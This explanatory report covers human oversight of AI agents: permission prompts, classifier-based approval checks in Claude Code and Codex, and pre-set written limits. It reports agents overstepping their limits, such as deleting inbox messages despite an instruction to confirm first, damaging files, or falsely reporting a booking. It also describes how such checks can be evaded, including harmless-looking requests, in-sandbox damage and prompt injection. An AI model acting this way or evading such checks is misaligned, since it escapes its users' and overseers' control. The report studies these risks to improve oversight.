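# Human control of autonomous AI agents: stepping in, changing course and answering for outcomes

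## What does control mean when software chooses its own actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. A person gives it a task, such as clearing an inbox or repairing a program, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out through other software. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Principals delegate to agents, as they do to people, to save themselves work, but the more they supervise, the less work they save. Research on human control of agents examines how much control a principal can keep after delegating. It draws on engineering, psychology, moral philosophy and law, and much of it predates AI agents.

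### One task, step by step

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Text alone can't open files or send messages, so the model needs a surrounding layer of software, which engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the means through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. The model writes a request, such as to open a file. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Each such action, taken through other software, is a tool call.

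Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical job in which a coding agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password field. To extend the example, the agent might make five tool calls. It opens the files that handle logins and finds the faulty check, edits the check so that an empty password fails, and runs the project's tests. One test fails because the edit overlooked the case in which the field is missing altogether, so the agent edits again, reruns the tests and reports success. The whole sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory, also called a transcript or, as in OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a trace.

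The principal asked for none of these five actions by name. The agent chose the fourth because of the test result from the third, and would have acted differently if the result had been different. Even the same task can go differently on a second attempt. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so one successful run is weak evidence about the next. The agent's closing report can also be wrong. For example, a flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation.

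### How far an agent can go

An agent's behaviour range is everything it could do, given its abilities, tools, access rights and running time. A principal who switches the agent on accepts this whole range, whatever the agent then does.

A new tool widens the range most visibly. The coding agent above might break the login page, but it can't email customers about it without an email tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gains a tool for changing a database and so may need a user's approval in new situations. The paper proposes certificates that state how independently an agent may operate, which a developer would have to renew after adding such a tool.

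Expanded access rights are less noticeable, because the tools stay the same and only what they can reach grows. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, the same agent can reach different data, with different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

The longer an agent runs, the more sequences of actions it could take. Suppose it has 10 possible actions at every step. Three steps allow 1,000 different sequences, and six allow a million. An eleventh action at each step would raise the six-step total by 77%, to about 1.77 million. Most of these sequences would be pointless and few would do harm, and their number doesn't affect how likely any of them is. But there are too many for a principal to prepare by listing everything the agent might do. Mistakes can also compound over longer runs, because each call builds on the results of earlier ones.

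Some of the actions open to an agent surprise even the people who wrote the rules. In a test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written. Anthropic thought it had found a better solution for the user, though an airline might disagree.

People can still be closely involved when an agent has a wide range of behaviour. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, as separate from that range. An agent with many tools may stop and ask its user at every step, and one that has only a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

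### Having influence and having control

A person who can shut down a machine can change what happens without necessarily being in control of the machine. The first people who had to work out this difference were debating autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to that debate and to Article 36, a British campaign group that was using it by 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes how widely the phrase caught on. Denmark, for example, declared that all use of force must remain under such control. Part of the appeal was that the older requirement, a human "in the loop", was too weak. An operator can be in the loop and only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. That operator has causal power over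 the weapon but lacks the information to use that power well.

People disagreed about what the phrase required. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, and others held that a human must decide on each attack, close to the time it happens. Another scholar, Roorda, thought that no operator needed to take part at that moment, provided the commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. The present argument about AI agents is very nearly the same, with tool calls in place of attacks.

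Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubted that existing procedures gave commanders enough understanding of the machines. Their account starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia who sees every reason to go out and help someone in the street, but is unable to, lacks control to that extent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which humans act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

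The first is **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and follows a pattern from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Where a reason R calls for an action A, the system does A if R holds, and would not do A if R did not hold. A system can therefore get good results without tracking those reasons. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which most of the wolf photographs contained, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a hypothetical email agent never forwards a research group's unpublished results and seems to respect confidentiality, but the files are just too large to attach, and the agent would send them if they were compressed.

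In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use a distinction from the literature on self-driving cars between proximal and distal reasons for an action. Proximal reasons are immediate and narrow (brake now, send this draft), while distal reasons are the plans, values and norms behind them. A car may brake, merge and yield perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Human employees learn distal reasons from training and from talking with their managers. Baum and colleagues argue that principals can't rely on either with an AI agent, so they have to spell these reasons out beforehand. This seems right, though people are not always good at stating their own values in advance.

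The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. No one person meets both requirements. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. The same split can easily arise with AI agents, since the developer knows how the model tends to fail and the user knows which correspondents matter.

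Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason. The account also leaves open whose reasons count. In the flight-booking test, a system that tracked the passenger's reasons might well have failed to track the airline's. The concept has since spread to automated driving and surgery, but Calvert finds that it still gives engineers too little explicit guidance.

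### What a supervisor does

Engineers came at control from the side of the operator's working day. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied people who oversee aircraft, power plants and robots through a computer. The model is a boss with staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, set out a cycle of five tasks:

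- **Plan:** decide what the computer should do and when it should stop.
- **Teach:** put the plan into instructions.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break in to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency.
- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better next time.

Already in 1984 they took it as given that the supervisor could not be aware of every event in the system at once.

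Those machines mostly executed what people had specified, whereas coding agents decide much of how to do the work themselves. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw their workflow. The researchers identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). Teaching now tends to come after review, and waiting has become a separate stage. The sample is small, and the participants saw Sheridan's scheme before they drew anything, so the similarities to it prove little and the differences are more informative.

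A second set of terms describes the person's role while the system works. A human *in* the loop decides before the system acts. A human *on* the loop watches it act and can step in. A human *over* the loop sets its goals and constraints. Baum and colleagues favour human-over-the-loop control for agents, with conditions set in advance for when the agent must hand a decision back.

Feng and colleagues make a finer division, into five roles that a user can have. They stress that developers choose the role, since the same model with the same tools can run with the user in any of the five.

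| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Runs the whole workflow and calls on the agent for help |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with feedback from the user | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
| Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers, signs off on consequential actions |
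| Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log and can shut everything off |

The two vocabularies don't match exactly. An approver is in the loop for a few actions and out of it for the rest. An observer has influence but very little control, because an off-switch can end a run but can't correct it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of leaving the user as an observer may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

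### Too many actions to read

Having a person review every action looks like the safest choice, but the review can take much longer than the actions themselves. Suppose an agent carries out 600 actions in an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. The review would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. One reviewer gets through only 180 actions an hour, so either the agent stands idle most of the time or the principal finds three or four people to watch it. Twenty seconds is also an optimistic estimate, because the reviewer may have to judge an action whose purpose depends on 300 earlier ones, and attention drifts over a long watch.

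Reading a summary of an agent's actions takes minutes, but it may come too late. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting routine replies and declining low-priority requests. Suppose it turns down every journalist for a month. Each refusal is polite and easy to defend, but by the time a summary shows the pattern, the journalists have called someone else. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing only summaries is too coarse to prevent this kind of harm. Between these extremes, a principal's control depends on being able to step in at the moments that matter, redirect the agent while it is running, and take responsibility for what it has done.

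## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used these prompts by default until August 2026. In principle, they give a principal a veto over every important tool call. Most of the evidence about how people use that veto concerns programmers, who took up agents first. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in what the evidence shows.

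### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. It timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't fully explain it.

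As people gained experience, they approved less and interrupted more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that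 asks often can still ask at the wrong moments.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In August, Vorwerck reported in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that Claude now worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase presumably comes from removing approval prompts, since each one was an interruption.

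OpenAI has published less about how its customers supervise Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of users inside the company had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, so such a rule allows almost any action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these permissions were just as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off altogether.

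### Monitoring or fatigue?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people are replacing one kind of control with another that suits long tasks better.

But the same figures could arise without anyone watching more closely. The study counted interruptions per turn, and a long turn leaves more time to interrupt. Suppose a user always interrupts about once in every 20 minutes of the agent's work. If that user's turns double in length, the share of turns with an interruption nearly doubles too, which is roughly the rise from 5% to 9%. New users may also step in on more than 5% of turns, because someone who refuses an action at a prompt has no need to interrupt. People who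 reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings may have pushed beginners towards approving each action.

Fatigue is another explanation for the rise in automatic approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures suggest. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because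 it may only reflect tiredness.

The same survey also gives some support to the monitoring explanation. Of the respondents, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they checked its logs or reasoning. Many people probably stop reading prompts out of boredom and partly make up for it by checking the work in other ways. That is a sensible way to supervise code, which people can test before they release it, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends emails.

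Agents have damaged files both with and without approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026; "YOLO" is slang for running an agent with no prompts) collected 290 reports of agents harming people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, a prompt appeared but told the user too little, showing a command without saying what it would do to the files. Even an attentive reader can't always work that out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

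### A high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. OpenAI's automated reviewer can't get bored, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

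The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which is slightly stronger evidence because it shows that they can say no. But plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. Testing how people handle commands they should refuse requires showing them such commands.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

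The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had blocked.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

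If the person and the check could each veto a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone would have blocked.

People did worst in the column of commands that the check wrongly allowed, where their review was most needed. They caught 6 of those 116, or about 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16, at their usual rate of 13.6%. Six is a small number, but an obvious explanation is that a command that looks innocent to a language model often looks innocent to a person too.

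People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise, and the testers had most likely stopped looking. Fifty prompts isn't many for the developers Anthropic describes, who face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

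### How far the result carries

The company chose the measure and was testing its own product a week before making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers protecting their own code might do much better. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But real developers see far more prompts than these testers did, and most of the commands are routine.

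The result also depends on the setting. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. A group of 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those 7, more than four times the testers' rate. That seems less surprising given that they had only 18 descriptions to read, all in plain language, and found problems often enough to have a reason to keep reading.

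Yan also tried sending people fewer prompts. For a second group of 44, a model approved 8 actions automatically and sent the other 10 to the person for approval, including all 7 overreaches. These people still blocked only 53.9% of the overreaches. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, though. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

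The gain of half a percentage point comes from one group of distracted reviewers, so it doesn't measure the value of human review in general. A careful person who caught half of the 116 commands that the check allowed would raise the number caught by the two together to 995, or 94.5%. To add that much, reviewers would need to notice things the check misses and get few enough prompts that they still read them.

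### How the automated check decides

Auto mode puts a second language model, called a classifier, between the agent and many of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's later documentation describe the order in which the harness handles a proposed action:

1. The harness compares the action with fixed rules that the user or employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt even in auto mode.
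2. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, and so do commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as the permission to run any Python program.
3. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review them later with version control, software that keeps a record of changes.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
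5. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.

The second look is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At the 0.4% rate, an agent that takes 600 actions in an hour would run into two or three mistaken blocks. But the second look also lets more bad actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted. The quick stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%.

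The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that the tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the classifier's decision, and the results because they may contain text planted by an attacker. Without this information, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

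By default, sending private code or secrets to an outside destination is the only kind of action a user can't approve in auto mode. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other absolute bans. Users can override the remaining rules by clearly asking for the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but specifically asking it to overwrite that history does.

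In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, the user may have approved something similar earlier or used a phrase loose enough to cover it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, or ends the run if no person is available.

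The rules can change without the user doing anything. In March 2026, programmer Simon Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) quoted a default rule that stopped the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, because doing so skips human review. By October, Anthropic's documentation listed this among the actions auto mode allows. Users can require human approval again with an "ask" rule, though the simple version recognises a command only by how it begins. Few people are likely to follow these details. Yet according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, so Anthropic's choices now determine when most users are asked to approve an action.

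### OpenAI's version

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can change only certain files and normally can't reach the internet. The agent can act inside the sandbox without review but has to ask before acting outside it. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI, as of May 2026 a person reviewed them unless the user switched Auto-review on. The table compares the two products, and its information on Codex comes from OpenAI's technical documentation, *Auto-review*.

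| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| When the check runs | Before most actions other than reading, searching and editing inside the project | When an action would leave the sandbox or otherwise needs approval |
| What the check receives | The user's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | Messages, tool calls and tool results, plus anything it looks up for itself |
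| When the agent has to stop | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How the user can overrule it | By asking for the exact action, unless an absolute ban applies | By approving one retry, which the reviewer examines again and may refuse |

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automated reviewer instead approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way in 4 of the denied cases, so only 3 reached a person. The drop from 720 to 3 is in line with the company's statement that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

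Auto-review blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. That is close to auto mode's 89%, but the tests were different, so the figures don't show which product is better. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the system guarantees nothing, and their own testers found ways to mislead it. A model hiding its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

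### Evidence from outside the experiment

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. It began with sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

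The difference is large, but nobody randomly assigned the sessions to a mode. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck, for example, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each tool call himself. Such sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm in either mode. Flagging could also distort the comparison. If auto mode sessions attract more flags for trivial reasons, a smaller share of their flagged cases will be serious even if the number of accidents stays the same. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

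Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built a set of artificial examples of deliberate attacks, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic made changes, auto mode missed 7% in a second test. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more believable. The attacks were much nastier than ordinary traffic, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

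In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried prompt injection, which hides instructions to the agent in text that it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. The test shows little about the benefit of auto mode itself, because the success rate against the newest Claude models was only 0.09% without any check. Auto-review made a visible difference for OpenAI's model, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded without a check.

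In March, Willison doubted the whole approach because a check made by a language model can give different answers to the same question. He preferred a sandbox, which applies fixed limits every time. The August figures partly changed his mind. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts tire people out and that auto mode is better than asking them to approve everything. But he noted that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He still prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm. That seems sound wherever it is practical, since an agent can't delete a database it can't access, but it also rules out many of the jobs people want agents to do.

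Despite its headline figures, Anthropic advises some caution about auto mode. It wrote in its engineering account that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action with care. Its August announcement still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

### Safe actions that nobody wanted

These tests all measure whether a check stops harmful actions. A principal also wants the agent to do the right job, and an agent can fail at that without doing anything that looks dangerous. The email agent that politely declined every journalist would pass a danger check each time. A person reading the prompts might have noticed the mistake after the third refusal, but the experiment with the 1,053 testers didn't measure that benefit of manual approval.

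An independent test in November 2026 came closer to this problem. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but doesn't say that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too, and the permission check allows it.

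Across the tasks, the checks approved 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). They also blocked some actions that were within bounds, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the checks could distinguish the two kinds. Using stronger models didn't reliably help. Willison's worry about consistency was also justified. Over three rounds with the same 24 out-of-bounds actions, Claude Code's check approved 13, then 10, then 16.

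The checks can't fairly be blamed for most of this, because 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. No reviewer could have applied those rules without knowing them from somewhere else. The user often does know them, which is the best remaining argument for asking a person. The project's owner knows whose files are whose, but may never have thought to say so. That knowledge helps only if the prompt shows whose files the command would delete and the owner reads it.

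Yang and colleagues then added one statement to the request saying what the agent was allowed to touch, such as files in the development area that belonged to a named user and project. When they reran the checks on the same actions, the checks missed 8% in Claude Code, 20% in Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% in Codex. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Some of Codex's remaining errors occurred because its reviewer considered how dangerous an action was instead of applying the user's limit. It rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

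The statement changed the agents' behaviour even more than it changed the checks. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-bounds action, so the checks had nothing to catch. Claude Code left the files and systems in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But these statements were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. A real user would have to think of the limits on their own, before seeing what the agent was about to do.

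## If not at every action, where should a person decide?

Besides approving single actions, a principal can control an agent by deciding beforehand what it should aim for and where its authority ends, and by checking afterwards what it did. Principals have no answer key like the one in Yang and colleagues' tests, but Baum and colleagues describe how principals could write down such limits themselves and improve them with experience. This approach, called anticipatory oversight in their paper, keeps approvals and interruptions, but mainly for situations that the principal has picked out in advance.

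The idea comes partly from management. In 1954, Peter Drucker argued that a manager should set goals and limits before a subordinate starts a complex task and judge the results afterwards, without stepping in along the way. Economists who study delegation rely on similar tools, such as lists of authorised actions and regular reports, because an employee's interests may differ from the employer's. Baum and colleagues keep these tools for a different reason. They think an AI agent needs limits because its dispositions may differ from what the principal wants.

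### A written agenda

Baum and colleagues call the principal's document a normative agenda, "normative" because it concerns what the agent ought to do. It has four parts. The right-hand column shows what the research-group leader from the earlier email example might write for her agent, which they call the secretary agent.

| Part | What the principal settles | A possible entry for the secretary agent |
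|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first when aims conflict | Answer routine mail promptly, but put students' needs ahead of speed |
| Limits of authority | Which actions, tools, data and people are in or out of scope | May decline meetings, may not send out unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Values, commitments and norms that apply when the rules don't settle a case | Students depend on supervision, and collaborators expect discretion |
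| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision to a person | An unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes, or a run of refusals to one group |

The considerations distinguish an agenda from a list of permissions. Suppose the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, and one arrives from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The rule still fits the message, but the past collaboration removes the reason for following it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because new information can make a sound conclusion unsound. An agent that has only the rule will decline the request, while one that also has the reason for the rule may recognize an exception.

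The principal can draw some of this from her existing roles. The group leader is also a supervisor, a colleague, an employee with a confidentiality policy and a recipient of a funder's money, and she can copy the obligations of each role into the agenda. These obligations can conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, so she has to say which comes first or make such conflicts an escalation trigger.

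Writing an agenda doesn't make an agent follow it. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Baum and colleagues therefore want several mechanisms to back up the agenda. Training can make the agent responsive to reasons, its decision software can block some actions even if the model proposes them, and outside safeguards such as a sandbox can limit the damage or bring in a person.

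### The students who couldn't get a meeting

The secretary agent declines some meeting requests, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. After a week, most of the refusals have gone to students who wanted supervision. The group leader cares deeply about mentoring and would never have agreed to this, but she couldn't have seen the problem from any single refusal.

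The agent followed the leader's immediate, or proximal, reasons, such as a full calendar, but missed a distal one, her lasting commitment to her students. It fails the counterfactual test for tracking because it would have sent the same refusals if she had stopped caring about mentoring, which means her commitment had no influence on what it did.

Approving single actions more carefully wouldn't reliably have helped, because each permission prompt would have shown her only one sensible refusal. An escalation trigger could work better, such as a rule that the agent must stop when it has refused more than half of the requests from any one group in a week. She wouldn't need to predict that students would lose out. But somebody would have to sort her correspondents into groups, and the trigger would miss any pattern that cut across those groups.

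Baum and colleagues give a second case, in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a legitimate interest in it. After half a dozen such favours, confidential work is circulating more widely than the leader would have allowed. A weekly review would reveal the pattern, but the leader couldn't get the manuscripts back, so a firm limit on the agent's authority suits this case better.

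### Specify, run, inspect

The principal develops the agenda in repeated rounds. They first specify it, perhaps trying a draft on simulated messages, and the agent then runs under it. Afterwards the principal inspects the trajectories for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda before the next run. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Short rounds can take place within a session, and longer ones over weeks or months.

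Inspection can reveal commitments that the principal never thought to write down. The group leader may discover how much she cares about students only when she sees the week's refusals. Inspection can also reveal choices that the agenda left open and give other people a chance to object. A student who was refused three times may know something about the agent's conduct that isn't in its logs.

The cycle depends on three requirements:

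- **Expressible:** the agenda must be able to hold reasons and exceptions. A fixed list of rules fails this requirement, even if the agent behaves well under it.
- **Inspectable:** the principal must be able to compare whole trajectories with the agenda. A million justifications that only a machine can read would fail.
- **Changeable:** revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. If every revision meant retraining the model, the agent would go on refusing students in the meantime.

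The number of interventions is useful information for the cycle. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that stepping in should be exceptional, and that people who have to step in routinely should replace or reconfigure the system. If one of the secretary agent's triggers goes off ten times a day and the person gives the same answer each time, that answer should become a rule.

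The person who supervises an agent often doesn't write its limits. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said another team had set up the agents: "I just use it". Such a person may spot a bad pattern but be unable to change the agenda. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and funders will dictate part of what a principal can write, and that the whole cycle takes time and attention that organisations would have to provide.

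### When people write the rules themselves

Yan tested a simple form of deciding in advance. A third group of 35 people set four rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only 39.6% of the agent's overreaches, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the 35 after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

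The main problem was that people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreaches back to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 they saw, or 67%, whereas people who decided on every action approved 40%. Part of that difference may arise because anyone strict enough to choose "never" didn't get the prompts. But this can't explain why the people who set rules did worse overall, because the overall result includes everything that "never" blocked.

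Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, although every attempt the agent made to read it during the day was an overreach. If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54.3% of overreaches without losing anything it needed. But they had to choose without knowing what the agent would try.

Yan's four rules were much cruder than a normative agenda, because they had no purposes or considerations and people couldn't revise them after a bad day. So the experiment doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, but it does suggest that many people will leave the hard parts of an agenda for later if the form lets them. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably shorter.

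### Reviewing a plan

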